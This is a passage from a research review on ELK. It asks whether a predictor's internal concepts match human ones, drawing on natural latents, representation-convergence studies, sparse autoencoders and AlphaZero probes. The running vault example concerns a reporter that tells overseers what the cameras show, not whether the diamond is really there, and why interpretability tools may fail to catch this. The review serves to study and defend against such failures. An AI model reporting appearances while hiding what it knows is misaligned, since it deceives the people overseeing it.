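Labels work similarly but cover fewer concepts. A network that reproduces the labels "cat" and "dog" must have some variable that separates the two in its training pictures, though it may be the wrong one, as with the huskies on snow. In ELK, people's labels are used to train the reporter, usually after the predictor has formed its concepts, so the labels give little reason to expect those concepts to be human-like.

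### What remains without human data

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as winning a game or repairing a program. A language model trained further this way starts with human concepts and may keep the useful ones, but the reward doesn't favour a concept just because people use it. The human-data argument therefore weakens as more of a model's ability comes from reward, and it doesn't apply to a system that learnt Go entirely by playing against itself.

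This argument is also weak for raw sensor data. Physics produces the footage from the vault camera, and human concepts affect the footage only when people act on them, for example when a thief walks towards the diamond because he wants it.

The second argument, which AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that many kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts because the environment's structure makes those concepts useful. This argument doesn't depend on who made the data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so babies must already have a short list of likely meanings. But babies all have human brains, so this is better evidence that people converge with one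 another than that machines converge with people. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations.

The hypothesis also holds for models trained on raw sensor data, provided that the data is rich enough to reveal the structure. It is less likely to hold for models trained by reinforcement learning, because they need to track only what affects their reward. If a model's reward doesn't depend on whether a stone is diamond or glass, the model may never learn the difference.

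### When one agent's variable can be found in another's

Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell take this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and ask what would guarantee that one model's variable can be worked out from the other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains the observations with a hidden variable *A*, and Bob explains them with a hidden variable *B*. The first assumption, *agreement on observables*, is that both models give every pair of observations the same probability:

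P<sub>Alice</sub>(*X*₁, *X*₂) = P<sub>Bob</sub>(*X*₁, *X*₂)

The second is *mediation*, which means that the hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once Alice knows *A*, seeing *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) · P(*X*₂ | *A*)

Bob's variable must do the same in his model. A further condition, *redundancy*, is that either observation is enough on its own to work out the variable, so that for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

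*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

Temperature is the standard example. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the positions and velocities of all the particles in two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either part gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the parts, because many collisions have scrambled any other information they might have shared.

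Other variables meet only one of the conditions. A list of every particle's position and velocity in both parts mediates, but nobody could work it out from one part. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because a measurement of one part would still improve a forecast about the other.

In Theorem 1, Wentworth and Lorell show that if a variable *M* mediates between the observations and a variable *R* is redundant over them, then *R* must be a function of *M*. Intuitively, both observations contain *R*, and anything they have in common has to come through *M*.

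The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of *M* is fixed, the two observations are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both equal *R*, so they always match. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither varies. So for each value of *M*, *R* can take only one value.

The theorem also tolerates some error. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, knowing nothing beforehand about its bias. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median result of the first batch (whether heads or tails came up more often) is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Theorem 1 guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

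Theorem 2 answers the original question for the case where Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both variables mediate. In that case, Alice can be sure that *A* is a function of *B*, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if *A* is a natural latent.

The "if" part is Theorem 1 with Bob's variable as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant one. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ as his hidden variable. *X*₁ mediates trivially, since someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing by seeing it again. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

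If Alice thinks in terms of temperature, Bob might use the particles' average energy, or a variable that no human has thought of. As long as his variable accounts for the connection between the two parts of the gas, it determines the temperature. This result applies even if Bob's ontology is alien, because it doesn't assume that his concepts resemble Alice's.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires that learners actually represent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's reason to expect this is that no mediator contains less information than a natural latent. A system that can carry only limited information from one observation to its prediction of another should therefore tend to carry the natural latent and little else. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and haven't proved it.

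### When the observations are noisy

Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. Alice and Bob know about two copies of the bit, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each with an independent 10% chance of being flipped. Alice uses the hidden bit as her variable. It mediates between the copies because, once she knows the bit, her only remaining uncertainty about them comes from the independent flips.

But it isn't redundant. Someone who sees only *X*₁ will guess the bit correctly 90% of the time, and the uncertainty left is

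−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If Bob's variable is *X*₁, he predicts the observations exactly as well as Alice does, but nobody can recover her bit from *X*₁.

Alice can't solve this by choosing a different variable. All four combinations of *X*₁ and *X*₂ are possible, so a function of *X*₁ is guaranteed to equal a function of *X*₂ only if both functions are constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the copies usually agree. This pair of observations therefore has no exact natural latent.

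*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that even a little noise can prevent two observers from computing any shared information with certainty. If one observation is a perfect copy of the other, they share one bit, and both observers can compute it with certainty. If there is a 1% chance that a random bit replaces the copy, the observations still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other, but there is nothing both observers can compute with certainty. Since real measurements are noisy, the theory has to rely on approximate natural latents.

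More data often makes the approximation good. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ were each a group of eleven noisy copies of the hidden bit, a majority vote within either group would be wrong only about three times in 10,000, so either group would leave less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two groups of 500.

However, there is sometimes a limit to how good the approximation can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two people who watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. It calculates the smallest possible errors when each feed is simplified to a single number and the two numbers together follow a bell curve. If a variable accounts for all the agreement between two very similar feeds, seeing the second feed after the first still adds almost half a bit of information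 about that variable. If the variable may leave some of the agreement unexplained, the best compromise has about a fifth of a bit of each error.

A biased die behaves the same way. A second run of rolls as long as the first halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. How much this matters depends on the question. For the exact bias, half a bit narrows the margin of error by about 30%, which rarely changes anything. For a yes-or-no question, half a bit of uncertainty can mean being wrong 11% of the time. The error rate on Carol's question about heads or tails was much lower because most coins aren't close to fair.

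### From temperature to diamonds

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a superhuman predictor is useful because it predicts better than a person. The theorem can't be relaxed to say that nearly equal predictions guarantee nearly equal variables, because *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) contains a counterexample.

A channel receives a million-bit message and outputs another million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence could change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty.

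One reader didn't see this as a fault, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up the brain. The same reader thought a realistic agent would keep the two theories separate, each with its own concepts, instead of looking for one set of concepts to cover both. That would help if the human were already considering the AI's theory, which is least likely when the AI knows much more than the human.

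Two results partly address this problem. One way of constructing the latents bounds how far apart they can be, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) adds that any latent that stays natural under every weighting of a set of models is also natural in each model separately.

The theorem can also apply to only some of what the agents observe. The vault owner's predictions may match the predictor's on ordinary footage, and temperature-like concepts could carry over there. Their predictions differ once a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, because the predictor allows for the picture tearing and the owner doesn't. So the theorem gives no guarantee in the cases ELK was meant for.

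The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists, and the function may be long or hard to find. Suppose Bob stores the full state of the gas in encrypted form. Encryption loses no information, so his variable still mediates and still determines the temperature, but nobody without the key could feasibly calculate it. A network has no reason to encrypt its variables or to keep them easy to translate. The theorem puts no limit on the direct translator's length, so it doesn't answer ARC's objection to penalising complex reporters, which was that the direct translator might be longer than the human simulator. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth takes the natural abstraction hypothesis to include the claim that translations of most human concepts are reasonably short, but that claim still needs separate evidence.

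Finally, nobody has shown that "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the feeds from two cameras in the vault. It would qualify only if each feed alone were enough to determine whether the diamond is there, and neither is enough if a fake could fool both cameras.

If fakes are rare, the diamond's presence may still be a good *approximate* natural latent. For example, if one in every 1,000 recordings that show a diamond shows a fake, such a recording leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the real diamond is there. But "the cameras show a diamond" is at least as easy to read from either feed. The two variables differ only when there is a fake, so they are almost the same under a theory that averages its errors over all cases. The direct translator has to report whether the diamond is present, while the human simulator's answer depends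 on whether the cameras show one, and a search over plans may well find the rare cases where the two differ.

Other observations might work better, such as the arrangements of atoms in the two halves of the stone. If these were *X*₁ and *X*₂, either half would show that the stone was diamond and not glass. But the owner and the predictor would then have to make the same predictions about the inside of the stone, which no camera records. A reader of *Natural latents* made a similar point, that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. Someone also has to choose how to divide the observations, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on this.

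### Many concepts at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts, such as those for a tree, its branches and its leaves, whereas a natural latent is a single variable. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with an information desk where each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Information that bears on two questions should go in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk never fetches it twice.

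In Kirchner's three-word example, the questions are what each word is. Each word contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within the topic. If each word has its own notebook, someone who asks about the first two words gets four bits, although those words contain only three bits between them because they share a topic. Putting the topic in its own notebook, tagged with all three words, reduces the total to three bits. If somebody forgets to tag that notebook with the first word, the first word's own notebook has to repeat the topic, and the total goes back up to four.

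A condensation is *perfect* if, for every set of questions, the amount of information one must look up equals the information in the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data correspond. A concept and all the broader concepts above it together determine the matching group in the other condensation, and vice versa. A weaker version of the result covers nearly perfect condensations.

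Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. They also point out that in a perfect condensation, each concept must be recoverable from any one of the observations it bears on. The noisy bit fails this test too. Eisenstat's more recent work relaxes the requirement so that a concept can be recovered from a sufficiently large group of observations, as with the eleven copies.

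In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes data for which two observers' concepts don't match one to one. For example, suppose a point moves up or down at random at every step. One observer summarises its path by its height halfway through, then by its heights at the middle of each half, and so on. Another does the same but cuts the path at different moments. Both summaries are good, but no height in one is the same as a height in the other. A few heights in one summary do nearly determine each height in the other, though. That might be good enough for ELK, since a translation that combines a few variables can still be short.

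Eisenstat also sees reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene won't have a condensation close enough to perfect for the strongest results to apply. This is a serious limitation for the vault, where the predictor learns from video. Demski adds that sometimes no condensation is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Gradient descent also doesn't directly reward a network for keeping its information easy to look up.

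Kirchner tested the scoring rule on small language models. On artificial data with known concepts, one common method for extracting a network's features got 86% of the way to the ideal score. On prompts that required the model to remember which of 50 words had come first, a simpler method did better. These tests show that the score can be used to compare methods, but Kirchner didn't test whether two good condensations agree, which is the claim relevant to alien ontologies.

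### Concepts about actions and minds

Yudkowsky has written that an advanced AI's thoughts will be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter, and gives him a 10–20% chance of being basically right. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in that case.

Yudkowsky made a more limited claim in his reply to Wentworth. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects less overlap with humans in concepts about what the AI can do, and the least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since an AI that experiences nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works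 on them. He considers human values and the willingness to accept correction heavily reflective, so finding a concept of electrons in a network would not reassure him about either.

This distinction makes his objection weaker for ELK than for the larger project of giving an AI good values. Whether a diamond is in a room hardly depends on the mind of whoever is asking, so Yudkowsky could be right about values and a predictor could still have a usable concept of a diamond. His view is more of a problem if the owner asks whether a plan would leave her deceived, since that depends on how she thinks.

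Several readers disagreed with him even about reflective concepts. Human minds are part of the AI's environment, and one reader argued that people could study an alien species and learn what it values or finds easy to understand without thinking as it does. Another expected any AI that predicts events involving people to represent what those people want, because that is an efficient way to predict their behavior. A third objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they call their values. The second reader answered that a good predictor would represent both, since both affect how people behave.

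These replies are convincing for a predictor whose data is full of people, but not for one trained on footage of an empty vault. When they are convincing, the predictor probably represents the owner's beliefs as well as her wishes, which again makes the human simulator easy to implement.

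## How closely present models' concepts match human ones

If the structure of the world leads every good learner to the same concepts, separately trained networks should represent things similarly, and more so as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening, and proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Other researchers have since retested the claim, and some have compared networks directly with people.

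### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Two networks' lists may differ in length and in what each position stands for, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture *i*, they found the set *V*(*i*) of the ten pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and the set *L*(*i*) of the ten whose captions the language model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average over all pictures of

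|*V*(*i*) ∩ *L*(*i*)| / 10

A score of 1 means that the two models agree on every neighbour, while unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that the two shared one to two of ten nearest neighbours on average. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

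They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved that in an idealised world, a common type of training makes the similarity between two observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

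Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. If bicycles and helmets appear together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is 2, the base-2 logarithm of four. The value is the same for photographs of bicycles as for sentences about them, so both kinds of data lead to the same similarities.

The proof requires that no two events look the same. The vault breaks this condition, since a real diamond and a perfect fake produce identical footage. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information and that specialised systems might not converge. They also point out that developers often try to make AI reason as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

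### What survived the retests

Some similarity measures give wide networks higher scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to try. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data.

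The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole layout of a representation. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one of these, centred kernel alignment, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

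However, a sample of 1,024 pictures is too small to show much detail, because a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million and found that the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between pairs of vision models, and between pairs of language models, was still 0.35 to 0.62.

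When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories much more than on detail. In a collection of a million pictures, overlap still rose with model ability for the nearest 1%, but not for the nearest ten items. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original small sample. Among the newer ones, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer aligned better with vision, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction.

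Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain part of this disagreement. Looking at ten neighbours in a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so a lower score doesn't contradict the earlier one. They also show that the correction for layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. But a different way of scaling the representations reversed the trends in one family, both for shared neighbours and for whole layouts.

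*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also tried to measure global agreement. For each model, it joined all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then compared the links in different models' trees. Agreement on the links generally rose with the models' ability, but the rise flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues then found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly measures local agreement.

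The original trend therefore holds for broad groupings, at least among the older models. Nobody has shown that it holds for fine distinctions between pictures and text, and the evidence on whole layouts depends too much on the method to be conclusive.

Short captions don't explain the missing detail. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to generate captions of up to 500 words, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. On a measure that ranks every pair of pictures by similarity, the two kinds of model reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The vision models' agreement with one another shows that the missing detail isn't noise. People may still be familiar with it, since they can see a car's pose even if they rarely mention it.

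### Translating between models without examples

Neighbour scores show that two models are similar, but not whether anyone could use that similarity to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator for *embeddings*, which are representations of whole passages of text. They had a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage appearing in both sets.

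The method converts embeddings from either model into a shared form, and from there into either model's form. A second network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. A converted embedding could look real but represent the wrong passage, so training also penalises the translator if converting an embedding to the other model's form and back changes it, or if passages with similar embeddings before translation have dissimilar ones afterwards.

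For each translated embedding, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings came from the same passage. It did 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of text models. Some of the best results came from pairs built on the same base network, whose embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation. But the method also worked for pairs with different base networks, whose untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance.

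The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar text. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 84% on the kind of text used in training to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. Other pairs did much better, and one stayed at 100% throughout. Accuracy in translating to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to try several starting points and keep the best result.

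This is encouraging for ELK because the translator needs no human labels, which might be wrong. But a good translator would also preserve a variable that both models used and no human would recognise, so its success doesn't show that the models' concepts match human ones. The models may also be alike because they all learnt from human writing. To use such a translator on the vault's predictor, researchers would need a second model whose representations they could already read, and that model might have nothing corresponding to information that only the predictor has.

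### Comparing models with people

Psychologists often study concepts by showing someone three objects and asking which is the odd one out. From enough of these choices, they can calculate dimensions that explain which objects the person treats as similar. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to language models and to models that also process images, using 1,854 everyday objects.

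The models' choices produced 66 dimensions. Xinhua (2025) reports that these correlated strongly with activity in human brain areas that respond to particular categories of object, and that the models that process images matched people's choices better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly reports that representations from models trained only to predict text can be used to predict people's judgements and closely match patterns of brain activity.

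The odd-one-out results are based on answers, which is a problem for ELK because a model could choose the same odd one out as a person either by representing the objects similarly or by predicting what a person would choose. The human simulator would do very well on this test. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a version that avoids the problem by using a vision network's internal representations. The two pictures with the most similar representations form the pair, and the third is the odd one out.

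A model's apparent concepts can also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), researchers calculated how similar objects were from lists of their features. The similarities from GPT-3's lists explained 89% of the variation in those from people's lists. When GPT-3 rated the similarity of pairs of objects directly, its ratings explained only 32%. People's answers were more consistent across tasks. GPT-3 is a very old model, so this result is more a warning about the method than evidence about current models.

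Some human concepts are harder to learn from text than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features such as emotion, but less well on those involving the senses or movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) links GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to its training on images. A predictor trained on video might instead have good concepts of movement and poor ones of emotion.

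Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as robins and bats in the category "bird". They grouped each model's representations of the items and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average score at the best layer was about 0.55. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.60, so larger models didn't reliably match the human categories better.

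The models did worse at representing how *typical* an item is. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer than that of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, and it was usually even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best. But a model may encode the fact that robins are typical birds in some way other than closeness between two words.

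They also measured how efficiently each set of categories organised the items. Their score adds the information that a category gives about which item someone means to the spread of the items within each category:

information + β · average squared distance from the category's centre

The weight β sets how much the spread counts, and a lower total is better. If eight items are split into two equal groups, naming an item's group gives one bit of information. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

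Part of that difference comes from the method. The procedure that formed the models' groups looks for groups with little spread, which is one of the two things the score rewards, and nobody chose the human categories that way. The agreement on category boundaries is therefore more convincing than the claim about compression. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

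### Good behaviour from disordered internals

None of these comparisons shows that a network stores a concept in one place. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that each generate a single image. Some had evolved through an open-ended search, and others had been trained with gradient descent to produce the same images. The outputs matched, but the networks trained with gradient descent were much more disordered inside.

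Kumar and colleagues call such a representation *fractured*, because the network learns what should be one piece of information several times in disconnected parts, and *entangled*, because those parts affect behaviour that should be independent of them. They suspect that such representations are common in deep learning, and they dispute the belief that larger networks will naturally have better ones.

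This would be a serious problem for a reporter. The predictor might track the diamond with one variable in daylight and another at night, neither of which works when somebody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that read the daylight variable could pass every test in daylight and fail after dark. But a network that draws only one image gains little from organising its knowledge for reuse. If Huh and colleagues' argument about many tasks is right, broader training would reduce the disorder, but experiments this small can't show whether it does.

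Researchers who want to find the concepts inside a large network often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a very long list. If *a* is the activation, *z* the strengths of the features and *D*(*z*) the activation rebuilt from them, a typical version tries to minimise

‖*a* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in *z*)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name what those inputs have in common.

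If the features were the network's real concepts, training another autoencoder should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared. They found the same problem in three language models, although some types of autoencoder were more stable than others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders that function alike can have different features.

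Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. The low overlap between runs has at least two possible explanations, and it doesn't distinguish between them. The model may have far more concepts than one autoencoder can list, so each run finds a different selection. Or its activations may not divide naturally into concepts at all, which would be much closer to the messy mismatch that ARC fears.

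Sparse autoencoders also have a limit that more computing power wouldn't remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In footage where nobody has tampered with the camera, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" always occur together. An autoencoder trained on that footage might find one feature for both. Researchers would naturally label it "diamond" and learn that it meant something else only after a theft.

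Anything that the features or Anthropic's natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct gets no label. It might be noise, familiar detail that the tool missed, or something nobody has a concept for.

### Looking for concepts that nobody can name

The experiments with people could hardly detect a messy mismatch, the kind that ARC fears most, because researchers chose objects that have names. Features from an autoencoder are easiest to interpret when they match a word, and an activation oracle's output is also in words. All these methods are more likely to reveal a model's concept that matches a human one than an important concept that has no human counterpart.

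Neighbour scores don't require names for concepts, and they reveal large differences in detail between vision and language models, but not what causes them. A high score doesn't rule out a messy mismatch, because a network with tangled internals could still put cars near other cars. Two models might also score low without such a mismatch, simply because one sorts cars by pose and the other by make.

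Most of these results would therefore be likely whether or not messy mismatches were common, so they are only weak evidence about how common they are. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular model has a messy mismatch, and that broad agreement on categories is 90% likely if it does and 95% likely if it doesn't. Finding that agreement should lower the 50% only to about 49%.

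The measurements are more informative about the textbook mismatch, in which a model represents the world as atoms and has nothing like a variable for "car". Vision models trained without captions group pictures in broadly the same way as language models. This is the most relevant result for the vault, whose predictor learns from footage. The evidence would be stronger if the pictures came from a fixed camera, because people usually photograph things they have concepts for and center them in the frame.

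Even if a predictor has a variable that looks like "diamond", the variable might not match the human concept. Philosophers call a version of this the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state occurs both when there is a diamond and when there is a convincing fake, it might represent "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "diamond or convincing fake" and be right in both cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't distinguish these meanings, because they measure only what varies together. It suggests studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks. For the vault, that could mean checking whether the predictor uses the variable to forecast what happens when a fake tears.

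Researchers could test for messy structure more directly by deleting everything in a network's activations that they can't describe, then measuring how much less accurate its predictions become. A large drop in accuracy would show that the network depends on something they haven't understood, though that something might not be alien. A small drop would be reassuring about ordinary inputs, but the deleted part might still matter in the rare cases where somebody has tampered with the camera.

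## Whether concepts move away from human ones as ability grows

Most measurements of how closely a network's concepts resemble human ones come from tasks that people find easy, such as telling birds from furniture. ARC worries more about predictors that have learned things people don't know. If networks drift away from human concepts as they pass human ability, we can infer little about those predictors from reassuring results on easy tasks.

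### Forecasts of a turn

Christiano and colleagues argue that gradient descent may reach some knowledge more easily than human science can, as in their AlphaFold comparison. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

The builder could answer by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. ARC accepts that this would be a valid reply but doesn't see how anyone would establish it. Whenever the builder suggests a way people might have discovered some fact, the breaker can say that it wouldn't have worked. So the argument shows only that nobody has ruled out a gap between science and gradient descent, not that the gap is large.

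It also doesn't show that the network's concepts are strange. A network could hold far more information about protein folding than any biologist and still represent it in terms of bonds, charges and water. ARC separately suspects that language models will become harder to understand as they pass human ability, but calls this only a possibility.

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, made a more specific forecast about how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes this relationship as a curve, but warns that the essay is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. The simplest models are easy to understand because they do little more than multiply each input by a number and add up the results. Larger networks are harder to understand, and Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to represent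 the concepts their tasks require, so they use confused approximations. Still stronger networks can represent those concepts fully, and Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until about human level, after which concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

Olah had evidence for the rising part of the curve, but the fall was a guess about systems that didn't exist. Hubinger suspected that the fall would appear only to a human inspecting the networks unaided. A person helped by AI assistants might find that networks stay understandable or become more so. That depends on whether the assistants could explain the new concepts efficiently enough, which ARC's argument about efficiency gives reason to doubt.

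Even the falling part of Olah's curve is less worrying than the messy mismatch ARC fears most. If an alien concept is crisp, researchers can at least locate it, see when it is active and study what it does.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect models' concepts to be close to human ones at any level of ability. In the version of "AGI Ruin" that MIRI last updated in 2025, he writes that the contents of GPT-3, which was far from superhuman, were very likely "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see them. He also argues that words capture only the surface of human thought, so a text dataset leaves out most of what went on in the writers' heads.

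The strong form of this claim now looks doubtful, because language models group everyday objects in broadly human ways and simple probes can detect many familiar facts inside them. Yudkowsky could reply that researchers found human concepts because they looked for them. A better test would need a system that is more capable than people and never learnt from them.

### Chess learnt without human games

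DeepMind's AlphaZero system learnt chess entirely by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network estimates who will win and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Together they play far better than any human.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether simple probes could read human chess concepts from the network. They took some concepts from the program Stockfish 8, which scores a position by adding up hand-written terms for things like king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether one piece pins another. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer and at many points during the network's training. For numerical concepts, they scored each probe by the share of the variation it explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no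 better than always guessing the average.

Many concepts became readable as AlphaZero improved. Probes for Stockfish's total score did very badly early in training, began to improve after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in the score after ten layers. A second training run produced similar results. These results are good evidence for the rising part of Olah's curve and for the claim that the structure of a task can lead a learner to human concepts without human data.

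The AlphaZero evidence is weaker about what happens past human level, because the network is superhuman only when combined with search. One result is also consistent with its concepts moving away from human ones. Stockfish has a term for material imbalance, which scores each side's combination of pieces. After about 100,000 training steps, this term became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, and earlier studies of its games had suggested that it values material differently from Stockfish. But the term was still readable in an early layer. The network may use it there and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

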